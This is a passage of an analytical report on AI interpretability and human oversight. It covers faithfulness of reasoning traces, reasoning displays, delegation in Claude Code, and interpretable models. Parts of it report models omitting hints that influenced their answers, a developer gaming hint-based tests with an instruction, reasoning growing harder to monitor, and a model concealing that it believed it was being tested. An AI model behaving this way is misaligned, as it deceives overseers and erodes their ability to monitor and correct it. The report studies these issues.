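Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues that found faithfulness rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, which suggests developers could improve faithfulness if they had a reason to.

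The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A high score also shows only that the trace mentions this sort of hint, not that the rest of the trace describes what the model computed.

The text shown to customers may omit influences that the trace mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them the trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases. The commercial summaries disclose somewhere between what the trace does and what the answer does, and their value as a check depends on whether the rewriting keeps the embarrassing parts. A developer that wants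 its product to look competent has some incentive to drop them.

Simply instructing a model to be open doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure isn't comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. The rate rose only to 21.8% when he added a notice that the reasoning was being monitored, but it rose to 100% when he told the models to look for hints and report them.

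With that instruction, the models appeared to report a hint 68.2% of the time in a smaller set of questions that had none, and in another experiment their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The false-alarm figure may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply that there was no hint. Still, if a certificate were based on hint tests, a developer could use an instruction like this to get a perfect score while making the product worse.

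Newer models can also solve harder problems without visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute published tests of this with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in these tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

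OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of previous models. The disclosure drew a lot of scrutiny, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputation alone may not be enough to make developers preserve readable reasoning. It wasn't enough in this case, though a developer that expected no scrutiny might have disclosed less.

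### Displays that help people catch errors

Some ways of presenting reasoning do seem to help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved the same problems in every format, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the traces. Participants had to say whether a trace contained an error and, if so, at which step.

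With plain step-by-step text, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. With a format that broke the problem into smaller problems, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

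In the study by Lim and colleagues, the planning format was the favourite, but it beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. Participants also rated plain steps the easiest format to understand and the one they would rely on most. A developer that chose plain steps would probably lose few customers, which is more encouraging than the finding Lim and colleagues emphasise, that people preferred the formats that served them worse. However, the sample is small, and finding one planted error in a trace of about four steps is much easier than checking pages of raw reasoning.

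Arguments for and against an answer are another promising format. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the arguments helped most when participants thought they could solve a problem given more time. Those participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they saw both arguments, 51.8% with a summary and 47.4% with the answer alone. This fits the idea that an explanation is most useful to someone who knows enough to question it.

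Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users to reason for themselves before they see the AI's answer. In their experiment, 29% of the people who read summaries described doing this unprompted and then comparing their own reasoning with the AI's answer. The button in the full-trace group was meant to encourage this too. That group had the lowest scores, so making people wait for the answer may not be enough to make them think about the problem first.

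Developers won't necessarily profit from the more useful displays. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues rated the two-sided explanation helpful 72.4% of the time, less often than the one-sided argument. A company that tested both on its customers and kept the one with better ratings would choose the one-sided argument, which led people to accept more wrong answers. The market can therefore reward the appearance of interpretability even if no developer intends to deceive anyone.

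Even a company that measured its customers' accuracy could reach the same decision. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and people accept its answers at the rates in the experiment. With the two-sided explanation, they would reject about 60 more right answers and between five and six more wrong ones than with the one-sided argument. The two-sided explanation would be worth having only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

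These numbers are rough, because the groups were small and people would probably accept more answers from an AI that was usually right. But they are some evidence that customers have more reason to prefer the more useful display when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Someone drafting an email loses little by accepting a poor sentence, while a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than one who spends ten minutes double-checking a right one. A hospital could find out which display suits its staff by planting known errors among past cases and counting how many the staff catch with each display, which a satisfaction survey would not measure.

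## Whether users choose to work with AI or hand tasks over

Workers tell researchers they would like AI as a partner, but how they use it depends heavily on the product. About half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are collaborative, while businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly hand it whole tasks. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, make most decisions about what to build and leave most of the details to the agent. They approve almost every action it requests permission for, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those requests with an automated check.

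Most of the usage data come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its products and profits when they use them more.

### What people say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. For each task, workers chose how much human involvement they wanted on a five-level scale. At level 1 the AI does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the AI can't do the task without the person. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 45.2% of the occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

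The same workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. So they were willing to hand over some work, but wanted to choose which. Their preference for partnership may be a little weaker than it looks, because people who are unsure tend to pick the middle of a scale. The survey was done in early 2025, when few of them had probably used an agent.

In a survey launched in April 2026 and reported in June, Anthropic asked its users more broadly what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. It approached a random sample of users and linked their answers to up to 20 of their recent sessions. Dropping anyone with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 people. Anthropic's software classed over half of them as hoping for collaboration, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

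The same person can hold both hopes. An accountant, for example, may want to hand data entry over to AI and talk through a tax plan with it. The collaboration category also included people who wanted their careers to still matter and people who hoped for new industries, so the share who specifically wanted to work alongside AI is probably smaller than the category's total.

Respondents to Anthropic's survey who delegated more to Claude expected AI to do more good on all six aspects of work covered: pay, job security, finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. Anthropic measured delegation by the share of a respondent's sessions in which they had handed Claude a task with little further input. Those who delegated more were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as everyone else to say that they were learning more.

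People who already like AI may hand more over to it. The pattern barely changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The respondents were also mostly men, and about half were programmers or managers. Still, many of these customers delegate and feel good about it, so a developer can't assume they would prefer a product that kept them more involved.

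### How a conversation gets its label

Usage records show what people do, but someone has to decide what counts as collaboration. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model reads the conversations and assigns each one to a pattern. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe five patterns, of which the first two count as automation and the other three as augmentation:

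- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over the task but sends corrections, for instance asking for a more casual version of an email.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude develop the work together.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for comments on her own work.

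Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration, and their classification determines whether augmentation makes up the majority of use. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analyses 3,364 task patterns from the Index data and counts feedback loops as augmentation, which gives an augmentation share of 78.7%. Feedback loops account for 32.5 points of that, so the share would be 46.2% under Anthropic's grouping, which doesn't count them as augmentation. Counting learning as collaboration is also debatable, since someone who asks Claude what a fixed-rate mortgage is may be using it much like a search engine.

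The labels also reflect only what happens inside the conversation. A lawyer who gets a contract clause with one prompt counts as automating, even if they then spend an hour rewriting it in a word processor. A student can also count as collaborating by going back and forth with the AI ten times, then hand in the result unread.

### Chat and business use since 2025

Chat users moved towards handing tasks over during 2025 and then partly back again. Anthropic (2026) reported these shares of chat conversations in its January report:

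| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

For the first period, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) originally gave 57% and 43%, probably because it left out conversations that fitted neither group.

Part of the August peak came from Anthropic's switch to a newer Claude model to classify the conversations. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the previous model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the whole fall from August to November. Directive use had risen since January whichever model classified the conversations, and in a wide range of occupations, so people probably were delegating more. But a four-point change between reports is weak evidence of a change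 in how people use AI.

In data from February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen slightly again in chat. Programming work was moving out of chat and into Claude Code and customers' own software, where people delegate more. Augmentation's share of chat could therefore stay near half while users handed over a growing share of their work elsewhere.

Businesses' software can send requests to Claude through an application programming interface (API), without anyone typing into a chat window. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of this use as automation in August 2025, compared with about half of chat use. Automation still dominated in November, but its share had fallen sharply by February 2026. The fall may largely reflect programmers working with an agent rather than businesses changing their minds, because Claude Code had come to supply a large share of API traffic and it splits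 a programmer's project into many small requests.

Even the 77% doesn't reliably show whether businesses want people involved. A company whose staff check every drafted reply to a customer can look the same in these records as one that sends the replies unread. The records do show that most of these businesses chose not to have a person guide Claude through the task itself.

The June 2026 report appears to be the latest in the series, since Anthropic dates the Index's last update to 26 June. The company has since published *Working with AI* (2026), for which its economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If so, much of the decision about who does what is made outside the product, where usage records can't capture it.

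### The same task in different products

The June report compares sessions that produced a blog post or article in different products. In chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work), the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic also had a model rate how much each user left to Claude's judgement, from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kinds of output. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, a less capable model, so it isn't explained by Claude Code users choosing the most capable models more often.

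People who want to hand over a blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the comparison doesn't prove that the product changed anyone's behaviour. Randomly assigning users to the two products would settle the question. Still, the result fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. It also means a developer can't treat its usage figures as proof of what customers want, because its own design helped produce them.

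Users seem to stay more involved when the work is more valuable. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn on the better-paid tasks, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

In the February data, chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier also iterated more and delegated less than newer users. Claude judged their conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task and other differences. They may have learned to get more out of Claude with practice, but users who had poor results may also have left before six months.

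### Experienced users of an agent

In Claude Code, more experienced users delegate more. Until August 2026, the agent asked permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

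The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is the work the agent does after one prompt). Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers supervise by approving each step, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the numbers have other possible explanations. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent when it asks for permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder projects. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users failed to notice.

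Users are also involved when the agent asks them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary, but they gave users a say before the direction of the work was settled.

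Users appear to keep most planning decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

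Expert users got more work out of each instruction, with a typical prompt setting off 12 actions, compared with about five for someone rated a novice at the task. Success was verified, by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. The ratings of expertise came from the same transcripts as the outcomes, and users whose sessions go smoothly may look more expert than they are, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, people who know the subject can plausibly delegate more safely, because they can describe exactly what they want and recognise when they haven't got it.

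### Replacing permission requests with an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, separate software called a classifier checks each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can still choose another mode.

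Anthropic's case for the change starts with how people had responded to the old requests. They approved 97% of them, but when Claude presented a plan for the work, they rejected 39% of the plans.

The 97% doesn't show by itself that people were careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through the session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

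The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they added almost nothing to it. A product that required both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

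The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A developer who adds more approval steps to make a product look well supervised could therefore make each approval less reliable.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product to support a decision it wanted to make, and it gains if customers leave its agents running for longer. The study may also have underestimated how well people spot dangerous commands, because the testers were not working on their own code. A programmer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The payroll company Gusto, which uses the new mode, reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, so the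 classifier evidently doesn't block everything, but we can't tell from that figure how many blocks were mistaken.

Records from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had picked their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

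None of these objections seems strong enough to justify the old requests. Even if real programmers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate. An outside team could repeat the experiment cheaply, and certifiers could also use planted errors of this kind as a test.

### Where involvement is worth having

Users probably treat plans and permission requests so differently because plans are less frequent and easier for them to judge. The software presents a plan once, in ordinary language, before the work starts, and the user knows better than anyone what she wants. A permission request may be one of dozens in an afternoon and consist of a line of code whose effects she would have to work out, and she has no advantage over the software in doing that.

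The 39% rejection rate is only suggestive, because a user may reject a plan just to add a detail, and Anthropic didn't test whether the rejected plans were worse. But the rate fits the split between planning and execution decisions. If a developer wants people to contribute substantially, it should probably involve them in a few choices about aims and approach, and leave routine safety checks to software, since software doesn't get tired.

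In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic advised governments not to require people to approve every action, but to aim for people being able to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but its experiment does support the case against requiring approval for every action. Monitoring and intervention still lack a similar test, since nobody in the experiment was free to watch the agent and step in. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless those reviewers see few requests and know the system well.

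Users had been turning off permission requests for some time. By June 2026, 62% had either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands of a certain kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed altogether. These choices are fairly direct evidence of what users prefer, because they had to go out of their way to change the default. Many chose no check at all, which is riskier than either the requests or the classifier.

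Developers have a commercial reason to go along with them. Users at businesses that adopted the new mode completed about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). More productive teams may have adopted it first, so the mode itself may have added less.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output at the company. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

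By Amdahl's law, if waiting for the user takes up 80% of a session, an infinitely fast AI would make the session only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. The fivefold gain is an upper limit, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch or busy with another agent, and some of the waiting leads to useful decisions. But a developer would still gain far more speed by cutting interruptions than by improving the model, and would have little reason to distinguish useful interruptions from the rest unless customers notice the difference.

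In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new mode to most of its other apps as the default.

### Control that attracts users

Two independent experiments suggest that giving people some influence over a product's results can make it more attractive. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was imperfect. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

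In a further experiment, limiting adjustments to a couple of percentiles did not make people much less willing to use the model. They seemed to want some control but cared much less about how much. Those who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process. A developer can therefore win over reluctant users by giving them a little control, and the wider adoption would count as a gain even if nobody paid a higher price.

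The same result could encourage developers to offer users only token control. If a tiny adjustment attracts nearly as many users as a large one, a developer has little commercial reason to allow the large one, even where people's corrections would be valuable. Claude Code's permission requests may have worked like this for newcomers, reassuring them while catching very little. This comparison is limited because Dietvorst and colleagues studied a simple forecasting model, and a user of a modern agent may not know enough about its work to want to adjust it.

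The other experiment tested a language model trained to collaborate. Developers usually train models to make each reply look as good as possible on its own, which favours answering at once over asking what the user wants. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarded replies that led to a better final result with less text and more useful interaction. This method can reward a clarifying question if it prevents a wasted draft.

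The researchers then had 201 people write documents with either this model or ordinary versions of the same one. People who used the collaborative model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is better evidence for human-partnered design than a survey of what people hope for, because these people had used the product, and it shows that involving users doesn't always slow the work down. However, nobody had to pay, the underlying model was small by current standards, and users have writing preferences that a model can't easily guess. A newer model that remembers a customer's earlier documents might need to ask fewer questions.

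A developer could run the same comparison on paying customers by giving half of them an agent that checks the plan with them before starting, then comparing how many in each group renew. Satisfaction alone would be a weak test, given how much people liked reasoning summaries that didn't improve their answers. The developer would also need to measure how often customers had to redo the work, since checking the plan is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes or improves the result.

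## What interpretability and human involvement cost in performance

An interpretable or human-partnered product can command a premium and still be a bad investment, if it is less accurate, slower or more expensive to build than the ordinary version. With everything measured in money per customer, the design pays when

*premium > loss from lower quality + loss from lower speed + extra cost of building and running it*

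The premium is what a customer would pay for the feature if both versions performed equally well. Suppose customers of the made-up assistant, whose explanations were worth €4 a month, want €2 off because it makes more mistakes and €1 off because it is slower. If it also costs €0.50 more to run, the developer is left with €0.50 a month. Most buyers in the choice experiments cared more about accuracy than about explanations, so a small drop in quality could use up the whole premium. But an interpretable model may not need a premium at all if it is cheaper to run or helps its owner find mistakes.

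For human involvement, the quality term depends on the team gain:

*team gain = result of person and AI together − result of the better of the two alone*

Team gain is a stricter test than whether AI improves people's results. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis 70% of the time, an AI 85% and the two together 80%. The AI has improved the doctor's results by 10 points, but the team gain is −5 points because the AI alone is more accurate than the two together.

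### Models a person can read term by term

Banks and hospitals keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. An explainable boosting machine makes predictions from such tables by adding up a separate score for each column:

*total = starting score + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(years in job) + f₃(debt) + …*

Each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot. The software builds it from thousands of tiny decision trees, each using only one column. It can also add a few terms for pairs of columns that matter in combination. The logit formula from the choice experiments, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*total*), then turns the total into a probability.

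Suppose a lender's model starts with a score of −2.0. An applicant's two missed payments add 1.1, her ten years in one job subtract 0.6, and her debts add 0.5. Her total is −1.0, which means a 27% chance of default. Without the missed payments, it would be −2.1, or an 11% chance. This breakdown is faithful to the model's calculation, as a scorecard's list of points is.

Reading the terms can expose mistakes that an accuracy score misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) used an earlier version of the method to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Anyone reading the asthma term could spot the problem and remove it. The model still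 predicted slightly better than a random forest, a common opaque method.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build interpretable models from the start. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, since a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also argued that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. When the input variables are meaningful and the outcome is hard to predict, many models reach about the same accuracy, and some are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

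In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin thinks this is partly because a company can charge for a secret formula, whereas a customer could copy three rules onto an index card. She also concedes that a good interpretable model can take more expertise and computing to find. So interpretability may reduce what a developer can charge even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

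Some critics doubt that interpretability should be the priority. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that medicine should ask for proof of accuracy instead. This argument is good when the proof comes from a trial of the system in use. The pneumonia model is a difficult case for it, because the dangerous term would have improved the model's measured accuracy on past records.

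Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tables of data and found no strict trade-off. But opaque methods have improved since Rudin wrote. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, that outperformed carefully tuned conventional methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. A bank can test its own case by training both kinds of model on its records and measuring how much accuracy, if any, the interpretable one loses.

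### A language model with labelled concepts

Unlike columns such as age and debt, the numbers inside a language model generally don't mean anything on their own. The start-up Guide Labs has tried to give some of them a meaning during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

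Guide Labs first had software label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. It then trained a network whose internal state, just before it chooses a word, is the sum of three parts: the labelled concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that the network finds by itself, and a residual for whatever is left. The score of each candidate word *y* is therefore also a sum:

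*score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)*

Here φ_c(*y*) is the contribution from concept *c* and ρ(*y*) is the contribution from the residual. In an invented example, "ballot" might score 5.0, with 4.0 from the concept of state elections, 0.5 from formal tone and 0.5 from the residual. Removing the elections concept lowers the score to 1.0. A user can suppress a concept this way without retraining the model.

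So the last step works like the lender's model. The earlier layers, which compute from the prompt how strongly each concept applies, are still opaque. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes through concepts, and removing the residual made little difference on several benchmarks. But that figure includes concepts the network found by itself, so the share from concepts that people labeled in advance must be lower.

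A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The additive last step mostly addresses this objection, because each concept's contribution is part of the calculation. Wrong or incomplete labels are a more serious worry. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Someone checking a hiring tool for bias would see only the "sports" label and miss the information about gender.

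Guide Labs also narrowed one of its claims. Its February announcement said the model could trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. The later technical report says only that it can find training data that the model represents as similar, and that this is not evidence that the data influenced the output.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's announcement of the technical report, compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems and has a large effect on the averages:

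| Model | Training compute | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

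Guide Labs says its model, Steerling-8B, scores within about 10% of the others on average and ahead of those trained on comparable budgets. The first claim is about right, since the other six average 57.8. The second is too generous, because LLaDA had roughly the same budget as Llama 2 and beat Steerling-8B by ten points. LLaDA is also the closest to Steerling-8B in design, since both are diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, after extra training on code and maths.

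The models differ in so many ways that these scores can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Guide Labs ran a better test by training otherwise similar models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the module predicted text slightly worse. As model size increased, the gap didn't grow, and several measures of interpretability improved. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

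This is encouraging, but even a fixed gap could be expensive to close. If closing it took 10% more computing (an invented figure) at every model size, it would add $1 million to a $10 million training run and $100 million to a $1 billion one. Guide Labs also has a product to promote, and nobody has yet built such a model at the size of the leading commercial ones. A customer choosing today would give up much more quality than the experiment suggests, because the models in the table date from 2023 to early 2025 and the best current ones are far stronger. That larger gap has much more to do with Guide Labs' budget than with interpretability.

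### Analysing models that nobody built to be interpretable

A developer can avoid that sacrifice by training an ordinary model and studying it afterwards, but then has to work out whether the explanations are true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods of analysing AI can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, because of faulty statistics, found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions.

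Anthropic long aimed to fully understand its models' mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team announced a shift towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

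Partial accounts are already useful to developers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and a second to reconstruct that state from the description alone. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped uncover cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

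The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools help a developer find faults in its own model, whereas a refused borrower needs an explanation of the refusal. Finding those faults is reason enough for the developer to fund the research, even if customers never pay for it.

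Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, is more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in very large models, and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a supporting result from Goodfire, where removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post also notes that outsiders can't tell whether this holds for commercial models with secret designs. If Cammarata is right, models could become interpretable with almost no loss of performance, and those such as Steerling-8B would lose much of their advantage.

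### When a team beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone, although they usually did better than people alone.

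Whether the team did better or worse than its stronger member depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, describes a task from the meta-analysis in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. In another task, identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, which was 9 points better than people alone. People who are good at a task also tend to be good at telling when the AI is wrong, which is hard for someone who can barely recognise a fake review.

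Teams also did relatively well at creating content, as MIT Sloan emphasised in its account of the research. A writer and an AI can divide up the planning, drafting and editing, while a yes-or-no decision is hard to divide. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not reliably change the team gain.

Those experiments used AI that is now obsolete, and the conditions for a positive gain become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the team gain was roughly −14 points. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, combining human testers with the classifier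 produced a gain of only 0.6 points.

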